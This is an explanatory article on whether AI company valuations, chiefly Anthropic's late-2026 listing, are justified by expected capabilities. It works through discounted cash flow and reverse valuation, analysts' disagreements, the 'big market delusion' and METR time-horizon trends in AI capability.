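# Are AI valuations justified by expected capabilities? How to judge, and why forecasters and analysts disagree

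## What is being valued, and the questions a verdict must answer

AI valuations are estimates of what companies that build, run or supply artificial intelligence are worth. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and a few very large cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, rent out the data centres that house them. Investors value these companies in the trillions of dollars. For independent labs like Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly all of that value is profit they have not yet earned, so it has to be judged as a forecast.

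Investors and economists have argued over that forecast since at least 2025. Outsiders tend to find the argument confusing, partly because people mix a claim about technology (how powerful AI will become) with a claim about money (what a share in an AI company should cost today). Getting from the first claim to the second takes several steps, and an error at any step can make the conclusion wrong.

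### Price and value

The price of a listed company is easy to calculate by multiplying the share price in the latest trade by the number of shares. Its value is an estimate of what the company ought to be worth, based on a forecast of the cash it will produce for its owners over its life. Two careful analysts' estimates can differ severalfold. "Valuation" can mean either price or value, but the figure in a headline about a "$1.5 trillion valuation" is a price.

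The standard way to estimate value is discounted cash flow. An analyst forecasts the cash a company will take in each year, net of everything it spends, then shrinks each year's figure to allow for delay and risk, and adds up the results. The yearly rate of shrinking is the cost of capital, the return investors demand for bearing that risk. At 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today, because $39 growing at 10% a year reaches $100 by then. With $C_t$ for the cash in year $t$ and $r$ for the cost of capital, the value is

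$$V=\sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

This is why a company with losses can be worth a great deal. A company might lose $10 billion a year for three years and then earn $20 billion a year permanently. At a 10% cost of capital, the losses subtract about $25 billion from its value today and the later profits add about $150 billion, which makes it worth $125 billion. Delays and a higher cost of capital reduce that value even if the eventual annual profits are the same. If the losses last four more years before the profits start, the value drops to $54 billion. If the timing is unchanged but the cost of capital is 12%, it drops to $95 billion.

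Computing costs cause much of an AI company's early losses. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Accountants spread that cost over the years the assets last, whereas a discounted cash flow valuation subtracts it when the company pays. Reported losses can mislead for other reasons too. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, attributed most of that loss to the accounting for convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

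Few people run a full discounted cash flow analysis before they form an opinion. The usual shortcut is the price-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by a year's profit. A "trailing" ratio uses last year's profit and a "forward" ratio uses the profit analysts expect next year. The inverse of the ratio is a yield. At 30 times earnings, a buyer gets $3.33 of current profit for every $100 paid. US government bonds pay about $5 with far less risk, so anyone who pays 30 times earnings is counting on profits to grow.

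The ratio is useless for a company without profits, so investors use revenue instead, often as a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A run rate of $50 billion based on one month means revenue of about $4.2 billion that month. For a fast-growing company, a run rate reflects current revenue better than last year's accounts do, but it assumes that revenue will continue at the same rate.

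A bubble is a period when prices are well above what reasonable forecasts of future cash flows can justify. A high price-earnings ratio doesn't prove there is a bubble, since the expected growth may arrive. Even a crash isn't conclusive, because forecasts can worsen after events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### The market in early December 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It was the first company to go public whose business is almost entirely frontier models, unlike Google, which also runs a search engine, and SpaceX, which also builds rockets. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold 980 million at $83, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Oreskovic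 gives the proceeds as $79.4 billion, probably after the banks' fees, and reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

The shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). On 3 December they reached $118.86, 43% above the offer price, when Eastmoney's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put the company at $1.57 trillion. That is only slightly more than the $1.5 trillion valuation at listing, apparently because the two figures use different share counts. The listing figure is fully diluted, meaning that its count of about 18 billion shares includes those that staff options and similar promises will create later. Eastmoney's figure implies about 13 billion shares, presumably those already issued. On the fuller count, Anthropic was worth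 about $2.1 trillion on 3 December.

Either way, the 980 million shares in the public offering are between 5% and 8% of the company. The price of those shares determines the valuation of the whole company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. A price that a few eager buyers set for a small part of the company is weaker evidence of its value than the trillion-dollar figure suggests.

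The prices for the other large companies are less recent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private and plans to list in 2027. Its last widely reported value was $852 billion, in The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*, from the first half of 2026. SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion, a price that covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. Nvidia trades daily, and *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a fall of up to 8% on 4 December erased roughly $330 billion of its value. That leaves the company at under $4 trillion, after it passed $5 trillion in October 2025.

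Technology shares last stood this high in 2000. Relative to profit, large US companies as a group looked almost as expensive as they did then, but technology companies looked much cheaper. The broadest measure divides the price of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by their average inflation-adjusted profit over ten years. The Next Web put this ratio at 38 to 40, which only the dot-com period, with a peak of 44.19, has exceeded in 155 years of data. The ten largest companies also make up 36% to 40% of the index, compared with about 27% in 2000. But the technology sector alone traded at about 30 times expected profit, compared with 50 in 2000. Nvidia traded at about 41 times, while Cisco, the star supplier of the internet boom, had reached 200. Today's leaders already make large profits. These ratios predate the autumn's falls, so they are a rough guide to how high prices got.

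A company can have healthy profits and still be overvalued. John Higgins of Capital Economics, a research firm, distinguishes a stock bubble, in which prices are too high relative to profits, from a fundamental bubble, in which the profits themselves depend on spending that will not last. Nvidia's earnings are real, but they come from other companies' capital expenditure, and a price-earnings ratio cannot show whether those companies will recoup that spending.

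AI stocks fell first in China. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), reported in late October that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese AI and chip companies, had fallen 40% in less than four months and lost some $480 billion. There was no obvious trigger; traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. After the fall, the index still traded at around 100 times trailing earnings, down from nearly 250, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. The 40% price drop alone would have lowered the ratio only to about 150. If the index and its ratio peaked at roughly the same time, rising earnings explain the rest of the decline in the ratio, so these companies' profits were probably growing while their shares fell.

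US shares were only about 6% below their record when Reuters made that comparison. In November the S&P 500 entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a peak, and the main US indexes reached seven-month lows on the day Anthropic began trading.

After a partial recovery, US stocks fell again on Friday 4 December. The S&P 500 lost 1.47% to close at 7,297 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia's problems included a late regulatory filing and a Senate hearing on chips that ended up in China. The wider worry was about OpenAI, whose revenue run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Shares in SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one Tokyo session. CoreWeave, which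 rents out AI chips, fell 12%.

Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% the same day. In Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, the technology analyst Luke Lango said the OpenAI figure challenged the assumption that "demand for AI is exponential", but he thought customers had probably switched suppliers rather than stopped using AI. Two flat months at one company are not enough evidence to show which happened.

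### From a view of AI to a view of its price

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy comes to use and that leads to further inventions, as electricity did. They disagree about how quickly its effects will arrive and how large they will be.

People who hold the breakthrough view expect AI to transform the economy within years, faster than any earlier technology did. They expect AI systems that can do most skilled work, including AI research, and economic growth far above any on record.

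People who hold the gradual-change view expect AI to have large effects that take decades to spread, because they think adoption will be slow and the work AI cannot do will create bottlenecks.

Whether AI advances through a breakthrough or gradually doesn't settle whether AI shares are a good buy or a bubble. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output by 2035, but half a dozen labs offer nearly identical models and competition pushes their prices down towards cost. A lab that investors value at $1.5 trillion today might then earn $20 billion a year. At 20 times earnings it would be worth $400 billion, so today's shares would be badly overpriced even though AI had been transformative.

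Now suppose AI spreads slowly, and one company sells a product that its customers find hard to replace. It will produce $12 billion of cash next year and 5% more each year after that. When cash grows steadily, the discounted sum equals next year's cash divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the growth rate. At a 9% cost of capital, that is $12 billion / (0.09 − 0.05), or $300 billion. If the market price is also $300 billion, the shares are fairly priced without any breakthrough.

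What separates a view of AI from a view of its price can be written as a version of the discounted cash flow formula:

$$V=\sum_t \frac{s_t\,B(A_t)-K_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $A_t$ is how capable AI is in year $t$, $B$ is the economic benefit that follows from that capability, $s_t$ is the share AI companies keep after their running costs, $K_t$ is what they spend on the build-out, and $r$ is the cost of capital. Nobody can fill in these terms with much precision. The formula is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree, and each term corresponds to a question:

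1. How fast will capabilities grow? Timing counts for as much as the eventual level. In the loss-making company above, a delay of four years removed more than half of the value.

2. How much output follows? A model can pass every test and add nothing to the economy until someone changes how they work in order to use it. Benefit and capability may grow at very different rates.

3. Who keeps the profit? The answer depends on value capture, the share of a technology's benefit that its makers keep as profit. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that Anthropic's opening price was "too rich for our tastes", and the unknowns he named included the size of the market and the company's moats, meaning advantages that rivals cannot easily copy. The question also has a different answer for each company. If customers are leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, the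 industry's total may hold up while OpenAI's shareholders lose. Errors compound here as well: someone who is 50% too optimistic about both the benefit and the share kept will overstate the resulting income by 125%.

4. What does it cost? Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta alone were on course to spend $660 billion to $690 billion on infrastructure in 2026, by The Next Web's count. Heavy use of the data centres would not be enough to justify that. The fibre-optic cables of 1999 still carry internet traffic, though the companies that laid them went bankrupt.

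5. How should investors discount the result? The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise the following week at about 95%. Higher rates lower the value of distant profits most, and AI companies' profits are mostly distant. Rates do not explain that Friday's losses, however. The bond yield fell that day, which by itself should have helped share prices, and more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, as noted in the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors had lowered their forecasts of AI companies' cash, or had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of holding them.

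## Working out the revenue and profit a price requires

Because an AI company's future cash flows are unknown, reverse valuation runs the discounted cash flow calculation backwards. An analyst starts from the company's price and works out how much revenue and profit it needs for buyers to get a fair return. This replaces the vague question of whether $1.5 trillion is too much with the narrower question of whether Anthropic can plausibly reach about $900 billion in revenue in 2036, though it can't show whether the price is right.

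### The calculation

Suppose an investor buys the whole company today, takes no cash out for $T$ years, and then sells it for a normal multiple of its profit. The revenue the company needs in year $T$ is

$$R=\frac{P(1+r)^T}{m(1-t)M}$$

where $P$ is today's price, $r$ is the cost of capital, $m$ is the operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs, before interest and tax), $t$ is the tax rate, and $M$ is the multiple of after-tax profit at which the company then sells.

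This example uses Anthropic's listing price of $1.5 trillion and a ten-year wait. The cost of capital of 9.74% and operating margin of 27.5% are those Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used when he valued the company in October, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). The tax rate of 25% and final multiple of 20 are round assumptions.

1. At 9.74% a year, money grows 2.53-fold in ten years, so the company has to be worth $3.8 trillion in 2036.
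2. At 20 times after-tax profit, that means a profit of $190 billion.
3. Before tax at 25%, the profit is $253 billion.
4. At a margin of 27.5%, a profit of $253 billion takes revenue of about $920 billion.

Anthropic's latest run rate is $81 billion, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 28% a year for ten years to reach $920 billion in 2036. Its profit that year would have to be about what Nvidia earned over the past year, which was $184 billion after tax according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). Inflation makes these targets slightly easier to reach, since $920 billion in 2036 would buy what about $720 billion buys today if inflation averages 2.5%.

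Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

| Change to the example | Revenue needed in the final year | Yearly growth from $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.92 trillion | 28% |
| Cost of capital of 12% | $1.13 trillion | 30% |
| Operating margin of 15% | $1.69 trillion | 35% |
| Final multiple of 15 | $1.23 trillion | 31% |
| Fifteen-year wait | $1.47 trillion | 21% |
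| Price of $2.1 trillion (3 December, fully diluted) | $1.29 trillion | 32% |

The margin does the most damage here. With a 12% cost of capital and a 15% margin together, the company needs $2.07 trillion.

The formula leaves out cash flows before the final year. If Anthropic burns cash until 2030, its owners will have put in more than $1.5 trillion by then, and the company will need more revenue for them to earn the same return. Early profits would reduce the revenue it needs.

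The calculation also leaves out new shares. If Anthropic issues 2% more shares every year to pay staff or buy chips, today's shareholders will own a smaller part of the company in 2036, and the revenue needed to justify the price rises to about $1.12 trillion.

Reinvestment is also missing, except as an implicit part of the multiple. At a 9.74% cost of capital, a company that paid out all its profit would be worth 20 times that profit if it grew by 4.7% a year forever. If the company had to reinvest a third of its profit, the profit would need to grow by 6.4% a year. That is faster than the world economy normally grows, so 20 is a generous multiple unless the company's cost of capital has fallen by then.

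Damodaran did a similar calculation in August, when the rumoured price was $2 trillion. In his slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he assumed an after-tax margin of 30% and a cost of capital of 10%, and found that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the market took ten years to mature, or close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. He didn't state the final multiple, but the fund manager Roger Montgomery's *A value investor’s framework for AI* puts it at about 14.5, which reproduces the result. That multiple is stricter than 20, but the margin is much more generous, since 30% after tax is 40% before it at a 25% tax rate. Combining the stricter multiple with the 27.5% margin would raise the revenue required at the $1.5 trillion price to about $1.27 trillion.

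### Where Anthropic starts from

Anthropic published its accounts in October in its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the previous year's, and it lost more than $8 billion running the business, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to an amended filing, $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

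Most of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026 came from non-cash charges on its convertible notes. As the company became more valuable, so did the noteholders' right to swap their notes for shares, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. In the first half, the charge made up $72 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion, including a similar charge of $21.9 billion. Without that charge, the third-quarter loss would have been about $1.4 billion.

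Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, calls the remaining $8 billion or so from the first half an operating loss. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, because the first quarter's operating loss would have to be about twice that quarter's revenue. Part of the $8 billion probably came from financing items.

The quarterly operating figures are more useful for judging a future margin. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was 8% of revenue. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, or 3% of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice. Without that expense, the margin would have been 26%, close to Damodaran's long-run assumption. But Anthropic presumably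 rented the capacity because customers wanted it, so revenue would have been lower without it.

Compute is Anthropic's largest cost, and Damodaran's reading of the prospectus is that it has fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. If it stayed at 48%, a margin of 27.5% would leave about 25% of revenue for all other costs, including salaries and marketing. Anthropic could reach that margin by keeping those other costs down or by reducing compute's share of revenue further.

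Revenue is less secure than its growth suggests. Five customers together supplied 25% of it, which would average around $800 million each over the first half. About 1,900 customers pay more than $1 million a year, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. But much of the revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can cut back immediately.

Anthropic's growth has also slowed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Damodaran attributes the slowdown to a shortage of computing capacity, gains by OpenAI, and some companies' moves to cheaper open-source models. Only the capacity shortage is reassuring, because it means Anthropic had more demand than it could serve.

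Even so, 47% in a quarter is far above the 28% a year that the price requires. The difficulty is sustaining 28% a year for a decade, from a base that few companies ever reach. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with over $1 billion of revenue extremely rarely grow by more than 100% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both growing much faster than that, so past companies offer little guidance on how quickly their growth will fade.

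The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic calculated its $81 billion run rate for the end of October by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and the monthly subscription fees by 12. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion a month earlier. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion.

Some of that gap is growth since the summer. But nobody outside Anthropic has verified the run rate. The company warns that holidays can affect it, that it may include fees from customers later found to have broken its usage rules, and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. The run rate also doesn't measure costs. Martin Peers, a journalist at The Information, complained in the spring that annualised revenue was "not exactly what investors need to know".

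Solving for the buyer's return instead of the revenue shows how much the next year matters. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes a price of $2 trillion and assumes that, after next year, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than a government bond pays. If it is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. The paper was published before Anthropic disclosed the October run rate, which already nearly matches the $82 billion case, so revenue would have to stop growing for that case to come true.

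Investors at the time of the listing looked only slightly further ahead, applying a multiple to forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Euronext. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is nearly 8 times that revenue. If Anthropic met the forecast, its revenue would then have to grow about 21% a year to reach $920 billion by 2036. Using a multiple of 2028 revenue leaves the assumptions about later growth and margin unstated, whereas a discounted cash flow analysis has to state both.

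### Why two analysts differ tenfold

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in October, almost exactly the listing price. He thought the company could reasonably approach $1 trillion of revenue by 2036, with the margin and cost of capital used above. He also assumed that each dollar invested would add three dollars of revenue, which implies about $300 billion of investment over the decade. Because Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, much of its spending on computing will reduce the margin instead of counting as investment. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) read the same prospectus and still found $2 trillion hard to justify, largely because of the company's spending commitments.

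Damodaran is much less certain than his single figure suggests. He compared reading the prospectus to looking at a kindergartner's report card to decide how much to save for college. His estimates of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. With the other inputs unchanged, the simple formula converts those revenues into values of about $330 billion and $2.4 trillion.

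New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, told investors in *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026) to avoid the shares at the rumoured $2 trillion valuation. The article drew on leaked financial accounts and appeared three weeks before the public prospectus. Its lowest scenario values Anthropic at $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's estimate.

The two assume nearly the same after-tax profit margin for Anthropic at the end of the forecast. In the $144 billion scenario, as Dina describes it, the margin rises to 20% over ten years and after-tax profit reaches $89 billion in 2035, which implies revenue of about $445 billion. Damodaran's margin is 27.5% before tax, or about 21% after tax at 25%.

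Part of the gap comes from revenue. New Constructs assumed growth of 20% a year from 2028, so its final revenue is less than half of Damodaran's. With New Constructs' profit of $89 billion, a multiple of 20 and Damodaran's cost of capital, the simple formula gives the company a value of about $770 billion today.

A lower final multiple reduces the value further. New Constructs also calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require a profit of $358 billion in 2035. If the cash flows before then roughly cancel out and the cost of capital is the same as Damodaran's, that implies a 2035 multiple of about 13 times profit. At that multiple, the low scenario is worth about $500 billion.

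That leaves about $360 billion unexplained, which must come mostly from losses and investment before 2035, or from a higher cost of capital. New Constructs put Anthropic's 2025 margin at minus 175%. If the margin in its low scenario rises from there to 20% over ten years, that scenario includes several years of very large losses. Anthropic's margins in the latest two quarters, 8% and minus 3%, already make that path look too pessimistic.

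New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 to justify the $2 trillion price. That is about 1.4 times the combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle today, but it is based on an after-tax margin of 10% throughout. A higher margin makes the requirement less extreme. With a margin of 21% and a multiple of 20, the simple formula requires about $1.2 trillion of revenue. New Constructs' own middle scenario, with growth of 36% a year from 2028, produced a value of $1.1 trillion, so the listing price isn't wholly out of reach even in its model.

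The low margin in the $2 trillion scenario reflects New Constructs' main argument, that Anthropic has no pricing power. The firm cited an index of what customers pay for a token, the unit of text by which labs charge, which fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.96 in early October. Falling prices reduce profit only if costs fall more slowly, and Anthropic's compute costs had been dropping sharply as a share of revenue up to June. The third quarter fits the argument better, since prices halved and the operating profit disappeared, but the short-term rentals alone could explain the loss.

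The $144 billion figure depends on early losses that the 2026 accounts make unlikely. Its revenue forecast is harder to dismiss. Growth of 20% a year for eight years would be excellent for almost any company of that size, but it would still leave Anthropic worth far less than its listing price.

### Whether anyone can value such a company

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks the whole exercise is a mistake. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, Phalippou (2026) argues that the inputs to a discounted cash flow analysis matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody knows those inputs for Anthropic. An analyst can perhaps forecast an electricity utility's cash flows, but Anthropic sells a product that barely existed a few years ago, in an industry where the technological lead can pass from one company to another within months. The essay's title ends "My Valuation Is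 Under $1 Billion", but that is a joke, and he offers no valuation.

He accepts valuation models in private equity. There, he says, a buyer has a business plan, a holding period and a target return, and uses a model to find the most it can afford to pay. Other people can challenge the plan and later compare it with the results. But he objects to the claim that forecasting a listed company's cash flows into the distant future reveals its intrinsic value.

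Phalippou also does a rough reverse valuation of his own. At 25 times earnings, a price of $1.4 trillion requires $56 billion of annual profit, which at a 20% net margin takes $280 billion of revenue. These figures are too low if investors have to wait for the profit, because he doesn't include the return they would want for waiting. If the profit takes ten years to arrive and investors want 9.74% a year, the price requires about $142 billion of annual profit and $710 billion of revenue.

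He jokes that the difference between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably depends on whether the analyst assumes perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. At a 9.74% cost of capital, the higher growth rate raises the final multiple by only 8%. Damodaran and New Constructs have much larger and more concrete disagreements, about revenue in the 2030s and losses in the next few years.

Damodaran answered this kind of objection in *ChatGPT did this!*, a set of slides from 2024, two years before Phalippou made it. He argued that refusing to make estimates does not remove the uncertainty, and that arbitrary AI premiums will replace the missing estimates. Anyone who buys Anthropic at $1.5 trillion is betting on some combination of revenue, margin and multiple, whether or not they write it down.

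That is a good defence of making estimates, but it doesn't justify much confidence in them. The plausible revenues for 2036 differ by a factor of 7.5, so a value of $1.48 trillion is one point in a very wide range, and its closeness to the listing price is weak evidence that the price was fair.

Phalippou's objection is weaker against a reverse valuation, which takes the price as given and makes no claim about intrinsic value. A reverse valuation can also provide a plan that people can check, a feature he likes in private equity. On the 28% path, Anthropic's run rate should pass about $103 billion in October 2027 and $132 billion in October 2028. If it were well below those figures, Anthropic would need faster growth later to justify the listing price.

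### The big market delusion

When a new market looks enormous, investors price each company in it as a likely winner. Any one of those prices may be defensible, but together they require more revenue than the market could supply. Damodaran and the financial economist Bradford Cornell call this the "big market delusion", and checking one company at a time can miss it.

Suppose AI products bring in $1 trillion in 2036, and investors have priced each of five labs as if it would have $400 billion of that revenue. Any one lab could have a 40% share, but all five would need a total of $2 trillion, so investors as a group have overpaid even though they were right about the size of the market. Uncertainty about who will win doesn't justify the prices, because the labs' expected shares can't add up to more than 100%.

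Damodaran's slides explain why competition doesn't correct this early on. Big markets attract unusually confident entrepreneurs and venture capitalists, who play down existing rivals, ignore future ones, and focus on growth while putting off the question of how to make money. Investors then justify each company's price by the size of the market, an argument that every rival can also use.

A simple test is to add up the revenue that the labs' prices require. With the inputs from the worked example, every $1 of price today requires about $0.61 of revenue in 2036. Anthropic's listing price therefore requires $920 billion of revenue that year, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its last funding round requires about $520 billion. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that a few private trades in July valued OpenAI slightly higher, at $908 billion, which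 would raise its required revenue to $560 billion.

SpaceX is harder to include because only part of its $1.77 trillion listing price is for AI. Its total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, according to R&D World. If half of its price is for AI, that half requires another $540 billion in revenue, bringing the total for the three companies to about $2 trillion. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese labs would need revenue on top of that.

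Estimates of the market these companies will share differ enormously. Anthropic has estimated its addressable market at $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of world output. Fortune (2026) explains that such a figure is the revenue a company could have if it captured the whole market, so it isn't a sales forecast. Damodaran is scathing about these numbers and called the $22 trillion that bankers estimated for SpaceX's AI business "more hallucination than estimate".

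Damodaran's estimate in August started from what companies spend. According to Roger Montgomery's summary of the argument, listed companies worldwide had operating costs of about $65 trillion in 2025, but AI can't replace rubber or wheat, so the market has to come mainly out of spending on labour. AI's share of that spending depends on which countries and industries adopt it, whether it can do highly paid work, and above all whether companies use it as a tool or to replace workers. Companies that use AI as a tool spend a small amount on it on top of the user's salary, but if it replaces the worker, they can spend money from that salary on AI instead. Damodaran's estimates range from under $1 trillion a year, for basic tools in selected industries, to over $10 trillion, for worker replacement around the world.

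At the bottom of that range, the prices are impossible to justify, since Anthropic alone would need nearly the whole market. At the top, Anthropic and OpenAI together would need about 14% of it. They now have just over half of the market, based on combined run rates of roughly $131 billion and the estimate in Damodaran (2026), *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, that all AI products and services currently bring in about $250 billion a year. If they kept that share, their prices would require a market of about $2.8 trillion in 2036.

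Damodaran's test of the whole industry is more demanding. He took $5 trillion as a conservative total price for all AI product and service companies and assumed a 20% after-tax margin, compared with 30% for Anthropic. To justify that price, the industry would need annual revenue of $5 trillion in ten years, 20 times what it has now, or more than $8 trillion in fifteen.

华尔街见闻's *从故事到估值* ("From story to valuation") reached a similar scale using a different method. It modelled the combined value of the big cloud companies' AI businesses and the model makers, currently priced at about $5.5 trillion, under different outcomes. If AI's revenue reached about 3% of world output, as electricity's does, and its profitability matched software's, the businesses would be worth about twice their current price. If revenue fell well short, or profitability fell to a utility's, they could be worth nothing.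 No industry today has both electricity's revenue and software's profitability, but AI wouldn't have to match both fully to justify a price at half the value of that outcome.

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so 3% of it is $3.6 trillion. That figure, the $2.8 trillion for the two labs and the $5 trillion for Damodaran's industry are all well above what Damodaran expects from basic tools and well below what he expects if AI replaces workers worldwide. So current prices make sense only if AI takes over a substantial part of the work that companies now pay people to do.

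## Measuring how fast AI capabilities are advancing

No AI model can yet take over most of the work needed to justify current valuations, so the case for those valuations depends on how fast models are improving. Forecasters judge the pace mainly by three measures. METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model's work on a real freelance project is good enough for a paying client. All three rose steeply in 2026, but only the Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring something customers buy.

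### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. It measures how hard the task is, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method behind METR's chart up to May 2026:

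1. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the answer.
2. It timed skilled professionals on them, typically with about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful times. For 29% of tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.
3. It ran each model on each task several times and recorded the successes.
4. For each model, it fitted a curve linking the chance of success $p$ to the task's length $t$:

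$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

5. It read off the length at which $p$ is 50%. The left side is then zero, so $\log_2 t=\alpha/\beta$.

A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length.

The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Late that year Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, though the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

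Those figures aren't fully consistent. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 hours in a year is a 5.6-fold increase, or one doubling every 4.8 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have meant a tenfold increase. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon of 27 hours, so reaching it would take about 2.6 doublings ($\log_2(167/27)\approx2.6$). The projected date depends on which period is used to estimate the doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's original paper, found a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated shorter times for 2024 and for the first part of 2025.

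| Period | Doubling time | Wait for a 167-hour horizon, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's latest estimate | 3.6 months | 9 to 10 months |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 12 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 16 months |
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 18 months |

The gap grows for more distant milestones. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which takes 22 months at the fastest rate in the table and 43 months at the slowest.

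The same data can support very different growth rates, depending on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. But *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The recent rate is better evidence about current training methods, but it is based on fewer models and a shorter period.

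METR argues that extrapolation is justified because an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. METR adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, so fitting a curve that levels off would mean guessing where the ceiling lies.

The trend is also more reliable than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a shift that large would move the date when AI reaches a month-long horizon by about four months, less than choosing a different starting year for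 the trend would. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

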